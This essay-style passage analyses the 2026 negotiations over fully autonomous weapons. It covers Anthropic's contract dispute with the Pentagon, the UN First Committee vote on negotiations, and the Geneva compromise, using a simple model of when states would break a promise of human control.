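In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, asked the US government for a much smaller commitment. It wanted its military contracts to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use", which would have included fully autonomous weapons because no American law forbids them in general.

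On February 26, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out Anthropic's position. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might still prove critical for national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He added that the weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet.

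In the model's terms, this is mostly an argument that *e* is too high. It deserves some weight because Amodei risked government business by making it. But he gave no error rates, and his claim concerned large models like Claude. The V2U reportedly recognises objects with a small program that anyone can download for free, so a company can't prevent such drones from being built by withholding its best model. The argument also weakens as the systems become more reliable.

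The negotiations went some way towards a compromise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on the "All-In" podcast, SecurityWeek reported, that he spent three months presenting Anthropic with scenarios. He said the company offered an exception for the 90-second missile scenario, then another for a drone swarm. Michael rejected this approach, saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

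Exceptions can make a promise easier to keep. If a state may automate missile defence, where seconds matter most, it gives up less by keeping people in charge of everything else, so *a* is smaller for whatever the promise still forbids. But exceptions also make violations easier to hide. A crew with software approved for shooting at missiles can also use it against small boats, and an outsider would find it hard to tell.

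The Pentagon said publicly that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it refused to rule them out. The two positions are compatible because a military can value an option that it doesn't intend to use. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of a war in which full autonomy would bring 30 units of benefit and 5 units of harm. Keeping the option is then worth 2.5 units on average, even if full autonomy would do more harm than good today. Michael made roughly this point when he said he needed a partner for autonomous weapons because "someday it'll be real".

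The government was willing to give up Claude for that freedom. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut the company off from defence work, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon had six months to remove it from classified systems, including ones it was using in the war with Iran. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

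The episode shows how reluctant a military can be to give up fully autonomous weapons even when it says it doesn't want them. It doesn't show how large their military advantage is, because Michael also objected to a supplier setting any limits on the armed forces, and the dispute over surveillance had nothing to do with weapons.

### The vote in New York

Governments faced the same choice at the United Nations on October 29, 2026, when the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to the Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

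Opposition had grown slightly since 2024, when the full General Assembly passed a resolution by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. United Nations records list only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as opposed, so the United States and Israel joined the opponents later. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from an international campaign coalition, gives the committee's 2025 vote as 156 to five, with eight abstentions. The votes don't measure opinion on a single question, because the texts changed from year to year. The 2025 resolution asked diplomats to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", while the 2026 one called for the negotiations themselves.

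Voting for negotiations also does not commit a country to supporting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for legally binding rules, counts 130 countries that support them, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. That is well short of the 163 that voted for negotiations.

China's position is the hardest to determine. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, says Beijing favours a binding agreement "when conditions have matured". This condition lets China support a treaty in principle while it waits to see how useful the weapons become.

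### The compromise in Geneva

The talks then moved to Geneva, where the 128 parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons began a review conference on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations on a rule book. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted an agreement within a year.

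The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, says the talks ran through Friday night until shortly before five on Saturday morning, November 21.

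The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of acting in bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

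Some states argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law applies to autonomous weapons and requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But it doesn't require a person to choose each target, so a state that relies on it alone has not promised human control.

More than 100 states replied that the weapons raise entirely new problems. Whoever activates one may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The UN human rights office also doubted that machines can make the complex judgments the law requires, and worried about who would be accountable for a wrongful attack. This is a reasonable case for new rules, because existing laws were written for commanders who know what they are attacking.

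The positions of some European arms-producing countries are less clear. According to Antena 3, Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. But IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Perhaps France and Germany were willing to start negotiations without committing to the result, or perhaps one of the reports is wrong.

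### Why object to a promise one could secretly break?

Military strength explains part of the split. A state without advanced drones gives up nothing by renouncing full autonomy, and it gains if stronger states do the same, so its vote is weak evidence of how useful the weapons are. Votes against the resolution are stronger evidence, but the states casting them may be acting on hopes for the weapons rather than knowledge of what they can do.

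Resistance to binding rules also suggests that at least some opponents expect consequences for breaking them, since a cynical government that could ignore its promise of human control undetected would lose nothing by signing. The American government has to reckon with courts, Congress, allied armies and employees who talk to reporters, so its *d* and *L* may be considerably higher than those of a more secretive state. A treaty would then bind the United States more tightly than its rivals, which is a good reason for it to ask for verification before it signs.

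Other explanations fit the Russian case better. An open programme is easier to test, staff and export than a secret one. According to Excélsior, Russia was also trying to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference, so some of its obstruction may have had little to do with autonomous weapons.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects can't be adequately predicted, and only to restrict the rest. Like the exceptions Anthropic discussed, this would leave some of the most useful applications legal, such as shooting down missiles. It might also allow attacks on supply trucks on roads where radio signals are jammed, but states would have to agree on whether attacking an occupied truck counts as targeting a person. States would be less tempted to break a narrow ban than a broad one, but compliance wouldn't be much easier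 to check, because software that recognises trucks can be retrained to recognise people.

The experts now have two years to decide whether the agreement should be binding. In the model, a binding treaty mainly raises *L*. If it raises *L* from 5 to 20 and the chance of detection is 10%, the break-even advantage rises only from 6.1 to 7.8. If the chance of detection is 50%, the same change raises it from 15 to 30. Making the agreement binding would therefore matter much more once there is a way to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.
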